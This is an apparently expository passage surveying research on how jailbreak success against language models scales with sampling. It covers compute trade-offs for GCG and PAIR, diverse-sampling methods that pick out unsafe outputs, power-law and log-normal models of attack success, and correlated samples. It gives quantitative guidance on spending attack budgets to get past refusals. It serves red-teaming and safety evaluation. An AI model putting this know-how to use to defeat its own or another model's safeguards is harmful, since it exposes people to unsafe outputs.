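Some attacks improve a prompt by calculation. Many of these need an open model, because they use its internal values to find changes to the prompt that would make a harmful answer more likely. They may run for hundreds of steps and then draw a single output. The computing power used for those steps could have been used to draw more outputs instead.

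In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) studied how best to divide a fixed budget between optimizing the prompt and sampling more outputs. They ran five existing attacks on four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 HarmBench requests. They saved the prompt from each step of an attack, drew many outputs from each one and graded them all. From these outputs, which totaled more than 5 billion tokens, they could calculate how well any division of the budget would have worked, without rerunning the attacks.

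One step of improvement used as much computation as drawing between 35 and 392 outputs of 256 tokens, depending on the attack. For GCG, a widely used attack that searches for text to add to a request, one step was equivalent to 92 outputs. Its 250 steps therefore used as much computation as drawing 23,000 outputs, and the usual procedure draws one output at the end.

Whether another step is worthwhile depends on how much budget remains. Suppose the remaining budget would pay for n outputs, and one step costs as much as c outputs. As long as success is unlikely, the chance of at least one unsafe output is about np. After another step, the attacker can afford only n − c outputs, so the step pays off only if it multiplies p by more than

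n / (n − c)

With c = 92, the step has to raise p by about 23% when n = 500, but 1% is enough when n = 10,000. An attacker with a small budget should use most of it on outputs, unless p is so close to zero that sampling has no realistic chance of success and a few steps may raise p many times over.

With the same amount of computation, drawing more outputs raised the attack success rate by up to 37 percentage points. It could also match the harm scores of the usual procedure with as little as a hundredth of the computation. Drawing 100 to 200 outputs after a shorter period of improvement matched those scores with the least computation. To reach higher scores, the best number was close to 500, the most that Beyer and colleagues tried, so a larger number might have done better. It made little difference whether they drew the outputs all at the end, evenly throughout or during the last part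 of the run.

Most of the attacks gained little from their many steps. Only GCG, and to a lesser extent an attack called PAIR, consistently produced prompts that worked better than the first one. PAIR samples an output after every step, so some of its success comes from repeated sampling. GCG's improvement came from reducing refusals. When a model answered, the answer was about as likely to be seriously harmful at the end of the run as at the beginning, except on one of the four models.

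The number of outputs also changed which model looked safer. With GCG and one output per request, the attack success rate was 25% on Gemma 3 1B and 32% on Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 outputs per request, where one harmful answer was enough to count as a success, the rate was 73% on Gemma and 65% on Llama.

A prompt can also help by making outputs more varied, even if it rarely works on any one attempt. Beyer and colleagues changed GCG's goal from making agreement more likely to making the first token less predictable. After 250 steps on Gemma 3 1B, the success rate with one output was 6% for the new goal and 20% for the usual one. With 50 outputs, it was 79% for the new goal and 87% for the usual one. Testing only single outputs would have missed that the new goal was nearly as effective over many attempts.

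The researchers read 400 outputs that the study's grader had called harmful and agreed with only 54% to 59% of its verdicts, depending on how they had selected the outputs. They estimate that correcting for this would lower GCG's 50-output success rate on Gemma only from 73% to 70%, because most of the broken requests had several flagged outputs. The correction would have to be larger if the grader tends to repeat the same mistake on the same request.

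The comparison of computation also depends on output length. Models that write long reasoning before they answer may produce thousands of tokens each time, so each output takes more computation. An attacker who uses a commercial service pays its prices, which may not reflect the computation involved. Beyer and colleagues didn't test models with more than 8 billion parameters.

Comparisons between attacks can easily mislead when the attacks are allowed different numbers of outputs. On Vicuna-7B, a 2023 model, Nguyen and colleagues compared a storytelling attack with one that rewrites the request. The storytelling attack succeeded on 32% of requests with one output, and the rewriting attack succeeded on 64% with up to 25. When both could draw at most five, the storytelling attack succeeded on 66% and the rewriting attack on 16%. The rewriting attack also went from five separate searches to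 one in the second comparison, so the number of outputs may not explain the whole reversal.

### Choosing varied outputs

When a model usually refuses, most of a large sample consists of similar refusals. Hajra and colleagues try to avoid spending compute on these with a method called Progressive Diverse Population Sampling. It starts many outputs, discards similar ones before they are complete, and finishes only a small, varied selection.

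To produce 64 outputs, their program begins 1,024 and stops each one after 64 tokens. It keeps 256 of these beginnings, extends them by another 64 tokens, and then keeps 64 and completes them. At each stage it looks for the set with the highest value of

average quality + λ × average distance between pairs

An output's quality is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave its tokens, which is low for garbled text. Distance is calculated from the target model's internal values and measures how much two outputs differ in meaning. The setting λ determines how much variety counts. There are too many possible sets to check, so the program builds one by repeatedly adding the most valuable output. The resulting set always has at least half the highest possible value.

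The selection uses no grader, so a grader's blind spots can't bias the search against unusual failures. The method works only if unsafe outputs differ in meaning from refusals. Hajra and colleagues mapped 1,024 outputs for each of several requests and found that the two usually differed, but they note that this isn't guaranteed.

The method broke 83% of requests on average with 16 completed outputs and 96% with 64, while independent sampling broke 45% with 16 and 70% with 64. For every model and test set, 64 outputs from the method achieved at least 97% of the success rate of 1,024 independent ones. Diverse beam search, an older method, discourages outputs from using the same words, but differently worded outputs can still all be refusals. It did slightly worse than independent sampling, breaking 43% of requests with 16 outputs and 61% with 64.

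The method took between 8% and 29% as long as drawing 1,024 independent outputs on the two models, out of four, where the researchers timed it. On Qwen3-14B, the figure was 29% for outputs of up to 512 tokens and 8% for outputs of up to 4,096, because generating the 1,024 beginnings takes little time compared with generating long outputs in full. On Llama 2 13B, it was between 10% and 17%.

The comparison with 64 independent outputs favors the method because it leaves out the tokens in the discarded beginnings. For outputs of 512 tokens, the method generates about 106,000 tokens, enough for 208 complete independent outputs. Those 208 would break more than the 70% of requests that 64 did, though Hajra and colleagues don't report how many. The method still generates fewer tokens than 1,024 independent outputs would, but its advantage over independent sampling with the same number of tokens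 must be smaller than the 26 points between 70% and 96%.

A small, varied set of failures can help developers who want to have people read the outputs or to train the model on them. Hajra and colleagues trained a model to avoid the unsafe outputs that each method had found. Before this training, at least one of 64 independent outputs was unsafe for 75% of requests. That share fell to 36% after training on examples from independent sampling, and to 24% after training on examples from the new method.

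Selecting outputs can't help much when unsafe ones are extremely rare. With 64 outputs per request from Qwen3-32B, the method got an unsafe output for only 43% of the AdvBench requests, and independent sampling did so for 15%. The researchers then made unsafe outputs more common with a small fixed addition to each prompt. With this addition, the model's single most likely output was unsafe for 64% of requests. Sampling 64 independent outputs raised this to 99%, and the method raised it to 100%.

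The method needs access to the model's internal values, which providers of closed models don't offer. Hajra and colleagues suggest that a separate open model could measure quality and distance instead, but they haven't tested this.

### When more variety stops helping

More variety can lower the quality of each attempt. In Hajra and colleagues' tests, higher temperatures and larger values of λ raised the success rate at first, then lowered it as more outputs became incoherent. Similarly, too many random changes to a prompt can make it unreadable to the model, which then won't give a useful answer.

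Some loss of quality is worth accepting to make attempts more varied. If ten outputs are effectively copies of one another and each has a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 50%. With ten independent outputs, that chance is 89% even if each has only a 20% chance of success.

*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) measures this trade-off on 50 school mathematics questions, with ten answers per question from Gemma 2 9B. Ordinary sampling gave correct answers 68% of the time, and at least one of the ten was correct for 92.5% of questions. Choosing ten dissimilar answers from a pool of 100 lowered accuracy to 51%, but at least one was correct for 91.2% of questions. Choosing answers that resembled the rest of the pool raised accuracy to 77%, and at least one was correct for 91.3% of questions. In both cases, the change in accuracy roughly cancelled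 out the change in variety.

Variety helped far more in the safety tests than in mathematics, probably because the typical outputs differed. The mathematics model was usually right, so choosing unusual answers meant choosing more wrong ones. A model that usually refuses produces many similar refusals, so choosing unusual outputs selects fewer refusals. This raises the chance that each chosen output is unsafe, as well as making the outputs less alike. The advantage should shrink for a request that the model already answers most of the time.

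## Why the average over many requests rises slowly

For a single request, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The success rate over a whole benchmark rises much more slowly. Over a wide range of N, it often follows a power law:

−log(ASR@N) = aN^(−b)

Here log is the natural logarithm, and a and b are positive constants that researchers fit to the data. Once an attack has broken most requests, −log(ASR@N) is close to 1 − ASR@N, the share of requests still unbroken. With b = 0.3, ten times as many attempts cut that share roughly in half. If p were 5% for every request, going from 10 attempts to 100 would cut the share from 60% to 0.6%.

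This is puzzling, because the benchmark average is just the average of many exponential curves. The explanation is that p differs enormously between requests.

### Two groups of requests

Suppose half the requests in a benchmark have a p of 0.1 and the other half 0.0001. The average p is about 0.05. The table compares this benchmark with one in which every request has the average p.

| Attempts per request | ASR@N, two groups | ASR@N, same p for all |
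|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 33% | 40% |
| 100 | 50% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 82% | 100% |

After 100 attempts per request, the attack has broken nearly all the easy requests and about 1% of the hard ones. From then on, the success rate can rise only as the attack breaks more of the hard requests. The average p doesn't predict how fast this happens, because nearly all of it comes from the easy half. Whenever requests differ in p, using the average p overstates the success rate for any N above 1.

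The two-group curve barely rises between 100 and 1,000 attempts because the benchmark has no requests of intermediate difficulty. If p were spread smoothly over many orders of magnitude, at every stage some requests would produce their first unsafe output, and the average would rise slowly but steadily.

### The pattern in the data

Brown and colleagues found this kind of rise in mathematics and programming. Pythia-160M, a very small model from 2023, solved 0.27% of a set of mathematics problems with one sample per problem and 57% with 10,000. If each sample had the same 0.27% chance of solving every problem, 1,000 samples per problem would already have solved 93%. The researchers took the power-law formula from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, where it related success on programming problems to the amount of computation used in training. The formula fitted most of their curves, but Llama 3 8B's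 results on formal mathematical proofs departed from it noticeably.

Models from the same family also had similarly shaped curves with the number of samples on a logarithmic scale. The curves differed mainly in their horizontal position, so a weaker model needed roughly a fixed multiple of a stronger model's samples to do equally well.

The jailbreaking data look similar. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, log-log plots of −log(ASR) against the number of altered copies were close to straight lines for text, images and audio. Many of the lines had similar slopes but different heights. For text attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later fit gives a = 3.4 and b = 0.31. With these values, the formula predicts success rates of 44% after 100 attempts and 82% after 10,000. The measured rates were 41% and 78%. If the same line continued, reaching 99% would take about 130 million attempts per request.

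These models all date from 2024 or earlier, but the prompt-injection results given earlier for Claude Opus 4.5 allow a rough check on a newer one. At one, ten and 100 attempts, −log(ASR) was 3.06, 1.09 and 0.46. Under a power law, this value would fall by the same factor with each tenfold increase in attempts, and here it fell by factors of 2.8 and 2.4. Those are fairly close, but many other curves would also fit three points.

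Even the original data depart from a power law in places. The line for GPT-4o bends slightly downward, so the attack improved faster than a power law. When Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 attempts to forecast the result at 10,000, they consistently guessed too low for the models that ended with high success rates. The curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 seemed to level off because of the grading. The attack on a request ended once the grader flagged an output, even if people later rejected that output.

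### Why the hardest requests set the slope

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues explained the power law. They plotted 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests individually. For each one, −log of the success rate fell exponentially, as the simple formula predicts, while the average over the same problems or requests usually followed a power law.

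After N attempts, an attack has broken almost all the requests with p well above 1/N and almost none of those with p well below it. The unbroken share is therefore roughly the share of requests with p below 1/N. For large N, this share depends only on how quickly requests become scarce as p approaches zero.

Suppose that, near zero, the density of requests at each value of p is

C × p^(b − 1)

where C is a constant. Adding up the density from 0 to 1/N gives (C/b) × N^(−b), which is a power law with exponent b. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the exact result for large N is

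1 − ASR@N ≈ C × Γ(b) × N^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. For b between 0 and 1, the rough count is at most 13% too high.

They also prove the converse. If the average follows a power law with exponent b for large N, then under mild conditions the density near zero must be proportional to p^(b − 1). Researchers can therefore use a measured exponent to infer how common very hard requests are. With b = 0.3, for every 100 requests with p below 1%, about 50 have p below 0.1% and 25 have p below 0.01%. With b = 1, the numbers are 10 and 1.

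The exponent therefore depends partly on the benchmark. Adding many requests that a model almost never answers would flatten the curve even if the model stayed the same. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common partly because benchmark designers deliberately include a range of difficulties, and partly because researchers pay more attention to data with a striking pattern.

The mathematics problems are a better test of the explanation than the jailbreaking data. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 independent samples for each problem, which gives a good estimate of p unless p is tiny. Hughes and colleagues stopped at the first success and drew attempts in batches of 60, so a broken request usually contributes only one success. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the exponent both from the distribution of p and from the average curve. The two estimates agreed closely for mathematics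 and less well for jailbreaking, and the researchers think the sampling method explains the difference.

The theorem also applies only when N is large enough that most requests have been broken. Gemini 1.5 Pro still refused half the requests after 10,000 attempts, so a straight line in its data isn't strong evidence about the requests with the smallest p.

### The Beta distribution

The Beta distribution, with positive parameters α and β, is a common choice for describing how p varies between requests. Its density is proportional to p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1), and its average is α/(α + β). Near zero, this density has the form that the theorem requires, with b = α. A direct calculation also shows why progress slows.

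The chance that a request survives N attempts is (1 − p)^N. Multiplying the Beta density by this factor only raises the power of 1 − p from β − 1 to β + N − 1. The requests that survive therefore have another Beta distribution, with β + N in place of β. Their average p is

α / (α + β + N)

This is also the share of the surviving requests that the next attempt will break. It shrinks as N grows because the easier requests keep dropping out, even though each request's p stays the same.

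The share that survives all N attempts is the product of the shares that survive each one:

1 − ASR@N = Π (1 − α / (α + β + j)), for j from 0 to N − 1

When j is large, each factor is close to e^(−α/j). Multiplying these factors adds up the terms 1/j, and their sum grows like log N. The product therefore shrinks like e^(−α log N), which equals N^(−α). Including the constant, the unbroken share for large N is approximately

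Γ(α + β) / Γ(β) × N^(−α)

With α = 0.3 and β = 5.7, the average p is 5%, as in the two-group example. After 94 failed attempts, the average p among the unbroken requests is 0.3%, and after 994 it is 0.03%. The share of requests still unbroken is 41% after 100 attempts, 21% after 1,000 and 10% after 10,000.

### Why Llama 3 8B was different

Some distributions of p don't produce a power law. For example, if every request has a p of at least 1%, even the hardest ones will probably succeed within a few hundred attempts. Once only the hardest are left, the average failure rate falls exponentially, as it does for a single request.

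Schaeffer and colleagues use this to explain why Llama 3 8B was the only model in the jailbreaking data whose −log(ASR) fell faster than any power law. The attack succeeded on all 159 requests within the 10,000 attempts allowed, so there was no group of requests with extremely small p to slow the average's rise.

Hughes and colleagues report a 94% success rate for the model, which they call Llama 3.1 8B in that passage. The difference may come from outputs that people rejected after the search had stopped. Either way, 159 requests are too few to show whether no requests are extremely hard for the model or the benchmark just didn't include any.

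### An exponent that keeps rising

In September 2026, Marco Biroli of the University of Chicago argued in *Escaping Alignment* that the attack success rate doesn't follow a fixed power law. In Biroli's model, p has an approximately log-normal distribution across requests, which means that the logarithm of p roughly follows a bell curve. Extremely small values of p are much rarer in this model than under a Beta distribution.

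The next table compares the Beta example above with a log-normal distribution that has a median p of 1% and a standard deviation of a factor of ten.

| Attempts per request | Unbroken, Beta | Unbroken, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 21% | 13% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 2.2% |
| 100,000 | 5% | 0.2% |

The two figures are almost identical at 100 attempts. After that, each tenfold increase in attempts halves the Beta figure but divides the log-normal figure by about 3, then 6, then 14. If a power law is fitted to a short stretch of the log-normal curve, its exponent depends on where the stretch lies. For large N, the exponent grows roughly in proportion to log N, and more slowly when requests differ more in difficulty.

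Biroli's measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two altered copies to above 2 at several hundred, with no sign of levelling off. This continued rise is evidence against a fixed exponent, because the slope of the Beta curve would have settled at α. The early part of the rise is consistent with a power law, since the unbroken share starts at 100% under any distribution and its slope must therefore begin near zero. In the Beta example, the slope is only 0.075 after two attempts.

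### Biroli's barrier model

The model comes from the physics of glasses, where a particle must cross an energy barrier to escape from a trap. In Biroli's version, the model being attacked must cross a barrier to produce an unsafe output. For one altered copy of a request, the probability that an output is unsafe is

p = e^(−A − h/T)

A is a barrier that belongs to the request and is the same for every copy. Each copy also has its own extra barrier h, which is random and never negative, and T is the temperature. If A is 2, no copy of the request can have a p above e^(−2), or about 14%. A copy with an extra barrier of 3 has a p of 0.7% at temperature 1. (The formula has a cap of 1 for the rare cases in which A is negative.)

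Across requests, A follows a bell curve. Within a request, h follows an exponential distribution, in which small values are more common than large ones. The average of h varies between requests. Biroli describes each model with five numbers: the average and spread of A, the average and spread of a quantity that sets the size of h, and the correlation between that quantity and A.

These numbers can distinguish two kinds of resistance. The average A was 2.68 for Gemma 2 9B but 0.47 for Llama 3.1 8B, whose resistance came mostly from h. For a typical request, the best possible copy would therefore work about 7% of the time on Gemma and 63% on Llama, though such a copy would be rare on Llama. The values also depend on the attack. Biroli mainly altered prompts by adding random noise to the numbers that represent them inside the model, which requires an open model. Stronger noise generally lowered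 the barriers. A smaller test with random changes to spelling and capitalization gave different values, but the same general model fit the results.

Because copies differ in p, Biroli keeps two budgets apart: N, the number of altered copies, and M, the number of outputs drawn from each copy. The chance that an attack on one request fails completely is

(average over copies of (1 − p)^M)^N

While M is small, the two budgets are almost interchangeable, so ten copies with one output each do about as well as five copies with two. As M grows, more of the outputs from a good copy repeat an earlier success, while outputs from a bad copy still fail. For typical requests, the loss becomes noticeable at about six outputs per copy on Qwen2.5 3B and eight or nine on Qwen2.5 7B. If making a new copy takes no more resources than drawing another output from an old one, drawing one output from each copy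 is always at least as good as drawing several.

The formula also predicts how the temperature T affects the attack, because T changes only the part of the barrier that comes from h. Biroli fitted the formula to Qwen2.5 3B's results at temperature 1 and used it to predict the results at four other temperatures. The errors were about four to seven times smaller than those of a simpler model in which temperature affects both barriers. The smaller errors support the division into two barriers, whereas a good fit to the success curve alone would not.

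### The test at 10,000 copies

Biroli fitted the five numbers for five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, all released in 2024. Biroli ran a much larger test on two of them, the chat versions of Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. This test used 100 altered copies of each of 400 harmful requests, with 300 outputs drawn from each copy. Biroli then used the fit to these data to predict the results of a separate run with 10,000 copies and one output per copy.

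Beyond 100 copies, the log-normal forecast of the unbroken share was typically off by a factor of about 1.2 for both models. A forecast based on a Beta distribution, which Feng and colleagues use, was off by factors of about 1.7 for the 3B model and 1.9 for the 7B model. The log-normal forecast also did better on requests that Biroli left out of the fit.

The 7B result is stronger evidence because the two forecasts diverge within a few hundred copies. For the 3B model, they are equally accurate up to about 300 copies. By then the unbroken share is below 0.1%, which is less than one request out of 400, so the comparison depends on very few unusually hard requests.

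The fit used 30,000 outputs per request, three times as many as the run it predicted. The test therefore shows that Biroli could extrapolate from few copies to many, but not that a small experiment can predict a large one.

Another weakness is that the main grader was often wrong. On the 3B model, a human check found that only 14% of the outputs it flagged were harmful. Biroli therefore repeated the analysis twice, once with a stricter grader, 79% of whose flags were correct, and once counting only outputs that both graders flagged. The absolute success rates changed a great deal, but the log-normal forecast remained more accurate than the Beta one, so the rising exponent doesn't seem to be caused by one unreliable grader.

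### From power-law to exponential growth

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, also find that a power law can break down, but they attribute this to the strength of the attack. They drew many outputs for each request, with and without extra text designed to weaken the model's refusals. Without the extra text, the unbroken share followed a power law. With it, they found that the share could fall much faster:

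1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

The constant ν is the exponent of the power-law part, and μ depends on the safest requests. If some requests have a p arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and the power law continues indefinitely. If p has a minimum above zero, μ is positive and the exponential factor eventually makes the curve fall faster than a power law. If the minimum is 0.1%, this factor is 0.90 after 100 attempts, 0.37 after 1,000 and 0.00005 after 10,000. The curve could look like a power law for several hundred attempts and then drop steeply.

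Schaeffer and colleagues had already worked out one example of this behaviour, in which the density of p is proportional to 1/p between a minimum and a maximum. The unbroken share then falls as (1 − minimum)^N / N, which is the same formula with ν = 1.

Halder and colleagues argue that strong attack text creates such a minimum by making even the safest requests fail occasionally. In their results, the curve for GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, stayed nearly straight under attack, while the curve for Llama 3.2 3B, from 2024, bent sharply. They conclude that the outcome depends on how strong the attack is compared with the model's safety training. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* reports similar trends for models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, with power-law growth for short additions to the prompt and exponential growth for long ones.

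The researchers built a simplified mathematical model of text generation, based on the physics of disordered magnets, to show how a minimum could arise. Possible outputs form clusters, some of which count as unsafe, and the attack text acts like a magnetic field that pulls generation toward the unsafe clusters. A weak field leaves some requests almost perfectly safe, while a strong one gives every request a real chance of failure. This makes the explanation coherent, but it isn't evidence that real language models work this way.

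### Biroli's reply

Biroli thinks the exponential drop comes from the limited size of the benchmark. In any finite set of requests that can all be broken, the hardest request has the smallest p. When N is well above 1/p for that request, the request accounts for nearly all the remaining failures, and the average over the benchmark falls exponentially. This would happen even if the wider population of harmful requests had no minimum p.

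In the data from Qwen2.5 3B, every one of the 400 requests produced at least 90 flagged outputs in 10,000 attempts, so the smallest p was about 0.9%. The curve should therefore turn exponential soon after about 100 copies, and it did. Biroli also drew random subsets of the requests. Each subset's curve followed the log-normal prediction until the hardest request in the subset began to determine the curve's shape, which happened later in larger subsets.

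The argument about finite benchmarks applies to any attack, so the results of Halder and colleagues can't by themselves establish a minimum p for all harmful requests. But Biroli's experiments used a different kind of attack, which added independent random noise to each copy. Biroli says the model doesn't describe step-by-step attacks such as GCG, one of the two that Halder and colleagues used. Strong attack text might really create a minimum p even if random noise does not.

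A grader's false alarms can also create an apparent minimum. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of safe outputs, even a request that the model never answers will seem to have a p of 1%, and its curve will fall exponentially. Biroli's main grader produced many false alarms. With the stricter grader, the curve for Qwen2.5 3B hadn't turned exponential by 10,000 copies, and the fitted model predicts it will at about 20,000.

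### What data would decide between them

The most direct test would be to repeat the attack used by Halder and colleagues on much larger benchmarks and see whether the exponential drop begins later. If the drop comes only from the size of the benchmark, it should begin later each time researchers add more requests. If p has a true minimum, that delay should stop growing once the benchmark contains requests close to the minimum.

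How far the start of the drop moves would also help distinguish a log-normal distribution from a Beta distribution. In the log-normal example above, going from 400 requests to 4,000 would make the typical smallest p about five times smaller, so the drop would begin about five times later. In the Beta example, with α = 0.3, it would begin about 2,000 times later. The log-normal shift could be hard to detect when requests differ less in difficulty. With the spreads that Biroli measured, the drop would begin only about 1.4 times later for Qwen2.5 3B and 3.3 times later for Qwen2.5 7B.

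The added requests would have to come from the same population as the original ones, since a batch of unusually easy or hard requests would change the curve. Researchers would also need to keep the attack text and its length the same, have people check the flagged outputs for the hardest requests, and continue sampling after the first success to estimate each p accurately. For a request with a p of one in a million, even ten successes would take about ten million attempts.

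## How correlated samples reduce the gain

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N is correct only if the attempts are independent. When attempts tend to succeed or fail together, the chance of getting at least one unsafe output in N attempts is usually smaller than the formula predicts. The size of the difference depends on what the attempts have in common.

### What attempts can have in common

Attempts on the same request share its difficulty, so if the bookshop assistant has just given away the ending of one novel, a second question about that novel is more likely than average to work too. But this correlation exists only while the tester doesn't know how hard each novel is. Once the tester fixes the novel, and with it p, a new independent draw succeeds with probability p regardless of earlier draws.

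Attempts can also be copies or near-copies of each other. This happens when software returns a stored reply, reuses a random seed or draws several outputs from one unusually good or bad rewording. Holding the request constant doesn't remove this correlation, because the attempts also share the stored reply, seed or rewording.

Prompts from one generator often resemble each other, including prompts for the same request. If the generator writes every prompt from scratch, the attempts on a request are still independent, and p is the average success rate of the prompts it tends to write. Because those prompts are similar, p is very low on any request where the generator's usual approach fails. If the generator bases new prompts on earlier ones, the attempts are dependent.

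Outputs can be similar without being dependent. A die has only six faces, but each roll is independent of the last. Likewise, 100 independent draws from a model can all be refusals in nearly the same words.

### The effective number of samples

Intraclass correlation, r, measures how strongly two attempts on the same request succeed or fail together. Score each attempt 1 if the output is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and let m be the average p over all requests. For two attempts on a randomly chosen request, the correlation between the scores is

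r = (variance of p between requests) / (m(1 − m))

This assumes that attempts are independent once the request is fixed. If every request has the same p, r is 0. If the model always answers some requests and never answers the others, r is 1.

A Beta distribution with α = 0.1 and β = 1.9 has an average p of m = 5%. For any Beta distribution, r = 1/(α + β + 1), which is 1/3 here. After one success, the next attempt on the same request succeeds with probability m + r(1 − m), or 37%, compared with 5% for an attempt on a new request.

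This correlation makes an average less precise. The variance of the sum of n scores includes n individual variances, each m(1 − m), and n(n − 1) covariances, each r × m(1 − m). The total is

n × m(1 − m) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average score. With n independent samples, that variance would be m(1 − m)/n, so the correlated samples are as precise as a smaller number of independent ones:

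effective number of samples = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As n grows, this number approaches but never exceeds 1/r. With r = 1/3, four attempts on one request are worth two independent samples, 100 attempts are worth 2.9, and the limit is three.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies this formula to language models. Survey researchers have long used it because people in the same household tend to give similar answers. Interviewing all five members of one household therefore tells a pollster less than interviewing one member from each of five households.

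The formula helps a tester decide how to divide a fixed number of attempts among requests. Suppose the tester can make 10,000 attempts, with m = 5% and r = 1/3. A test of 100 requests with 100 attempts each is equivalent to about 294 independent samples, and its estimate of m has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. A test of 2,500 requests with four attempts each is equivalent to 5,000 independent samples, and its standard error is 0.3 points. A tester who wrongly treated all 10,000 attempts as independent would report a standard error of 0.2 points in both cases.

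Bay and Yearick therefore recommend making about 1/r attempts per problem and using the rest of the budget to test more problems. This advice suits a tester who treats the benchmark as a sample from a larger population of requests. If only the requests in the benchmark matter, their differences in difficulty add no uncertainty, and more attempts on each one keep improving the estimate.

### Why the chance of at least one success is different

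The ceiling of 1/r applies to the precision of an average. It doesn't limit ASR@N, which keeps rising with N as long as some unbroken requests have a p above zero. But correlation lowers ASR@N, and a short proof shows that the formula for independent samples gives an upper bound on it.

For N of 2 or more, the curve (1 − p)^N, a request's chance of surviving N attempts, bends upward, because its second derivative, N(N − 1)(1 − p)^(N − 2), is never negative. Jensen's inequality says that for such a curve, the average of the values is at least as large as the value at the average:

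average of (1 − p)^N ≥ (1 − m)^N

Subtracting both sides from 1 reverses the inequality:

ASR@N ≤ 1 − (1 − m)^N

The two sides are equal only when every request has the same p, or when N is 1.

The same proof covers attempts on one request that share a hidden influence, such as a server setting that changes from day to day, so that p varies between days instead of between requests. But it doesn't cover attempts that a tester has deliberately made different. Suppose one of two prompts always works, the other never does, and the tester doesn't know which is which. Each has a 50% chance of being the one that works, so the formula for independent attempts gives a 75% chance of at least one success, but sending both always succeeds. Methods for choosing varied attempts are designed to get closer to this situation.

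Because r measures correlation, it is tempting to put the effective number of samples into the independent formula in place of N. Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, suggest the effective number as a rough guide to how many attempts really count towards pass@k, while calling the adjustment crude. The Beta example shows how far off the result can be:

| Attempts per request | Independent formula with average p | True ASR@N | Formula with effective number |
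|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 18.5% | 12.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 34.5% | 14.0% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 47.9% | 14.2% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 58.6% | 14.3% |

At 100 attempts, the independent formula gives almost three times the true figure, while the adjusted formula gives less than half of it. The adjusted figure cannot rise above 14.3%, because the effective number never exceeds three.

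No adjustment based on r alone can fix this, because benchmarks with the same average p and the same r can have very different success rates. If 13.6% of requests have a p of 36.7% and the model never answers the rest, the average p is still 5% and r is still 1/3, but ASR@100 is 13.6% and more attempts can't raise the success rate. If instead 5.4% of requests have a p of 57.8% and the rest have a p of 2%, the average p and r are unchanged, but ASR@100 is 87%. For a large N, the success rate depends mostly on how many requests have a p near zero, and r gives little information about that.

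Using the effective number of attempts does work when the extra attempts are exact copies. Suppose a tester has 100 recorded attempts on one request, but the software recorded each of 20 independent attempts five times. The effective number is 20. If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, instead of the 99.4% expected from 100 independent attempts.

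### What Bay and Yearick measured

Bay and Yearick estimated r from the mathematics samples that Brown and colleagues published in 2024, which contain 10,000 independent answers per problem. The problems come from GSM8K, which has school-level problems, and MATH, which has competition problems.

| Benchmark and model | Average success rate | r | Ceiling, 1/r | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
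| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 77% | 0.47 | 2.1 | 100% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 70B | 93% | 0.41 | 2.5 | 100% |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 27% | 0.48 | 2.1 | 98% |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 48% | 0.61 | 1.6 | 98% |

For estimating a model's average score, 10,000 answers to one problem are therefore worth about two independent samples. But 10,000 answers per problem were enough to solve nearly every problem at least once. Llama 3 8B solved 98% of MATH problems this way, whereas putting the effective number of samples into the formula for independent samples would predict only 48%.

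All of this correlation comes from differences between problems, since each answer was an independent draw. To look for correlation within a problem, Bay and Yearick used another public set of answers, which they call a dependent-draw log. It contains five runs of Llama 3.2 1B, a small 2024 model, on 500 competition problems, with 256 answers per problem in each run. If some shared influence helped or hurt all the answers in a run, a problem's success rate would vary more between runs than it would by chance.

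The log's draws were very nearly independent once the problem was fixed, with almost no extra variation. The estimated correlation was 0.0007 within a problem, compared with 0.40 between problems. At a correlation of 0.0007, 256 answers estimate a problem's p about as precisely as 217 independent ones.

The answers were still repetitive. For the median problem, the 256 answers had about as much variety as 13 equally common answers. Bay and Yearick conclude that the 256 tries "reduce to about thirteen", but that number measures how concentrated the answers are, not how many independent chances the model had to find the right one. If the correct answer has a probability of 1%, 256 independent draws have a 92% chance of including it at least once, whether the other draws contain two different wrong answers or 200.

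Concentration matters a lot when someone must choose an answer without knowing which is correct. In this log, 88% of problems had at least one correct answer among the 256, but the most common answer was correct for only 45%. The share of problems where the most common answer was correct had almost stopped rising by about 64 answers. An attacker who can recognize a useful output doesn't face this limit.

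These measurements support treating repeated draws from a fixed prompt as independent, at least for small open models running on a tester's own computers. However, they come only from mathematics problems. A commercial service might also reuse stored replies or restrict an account after several suspicious requests, and either would make later attempts depend on earlier ones.

Changing the prompt can also lower the correlation. In *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 12 benchmarks and found that using several prompt templates lowered the correlation in 55 of the 60 model-benchmark combinations, by 16% on average. So part of a question's apparent difficulty comes from how it is asked. If r fell by 16% from 0.5, the ceiling would rise only from 2 to 2.4, but we can infer little from that about the chance that at least one sample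 succeeds. A new wording could help much more on a request where the original wording has a p near zero.

### When 100 attempts are really one

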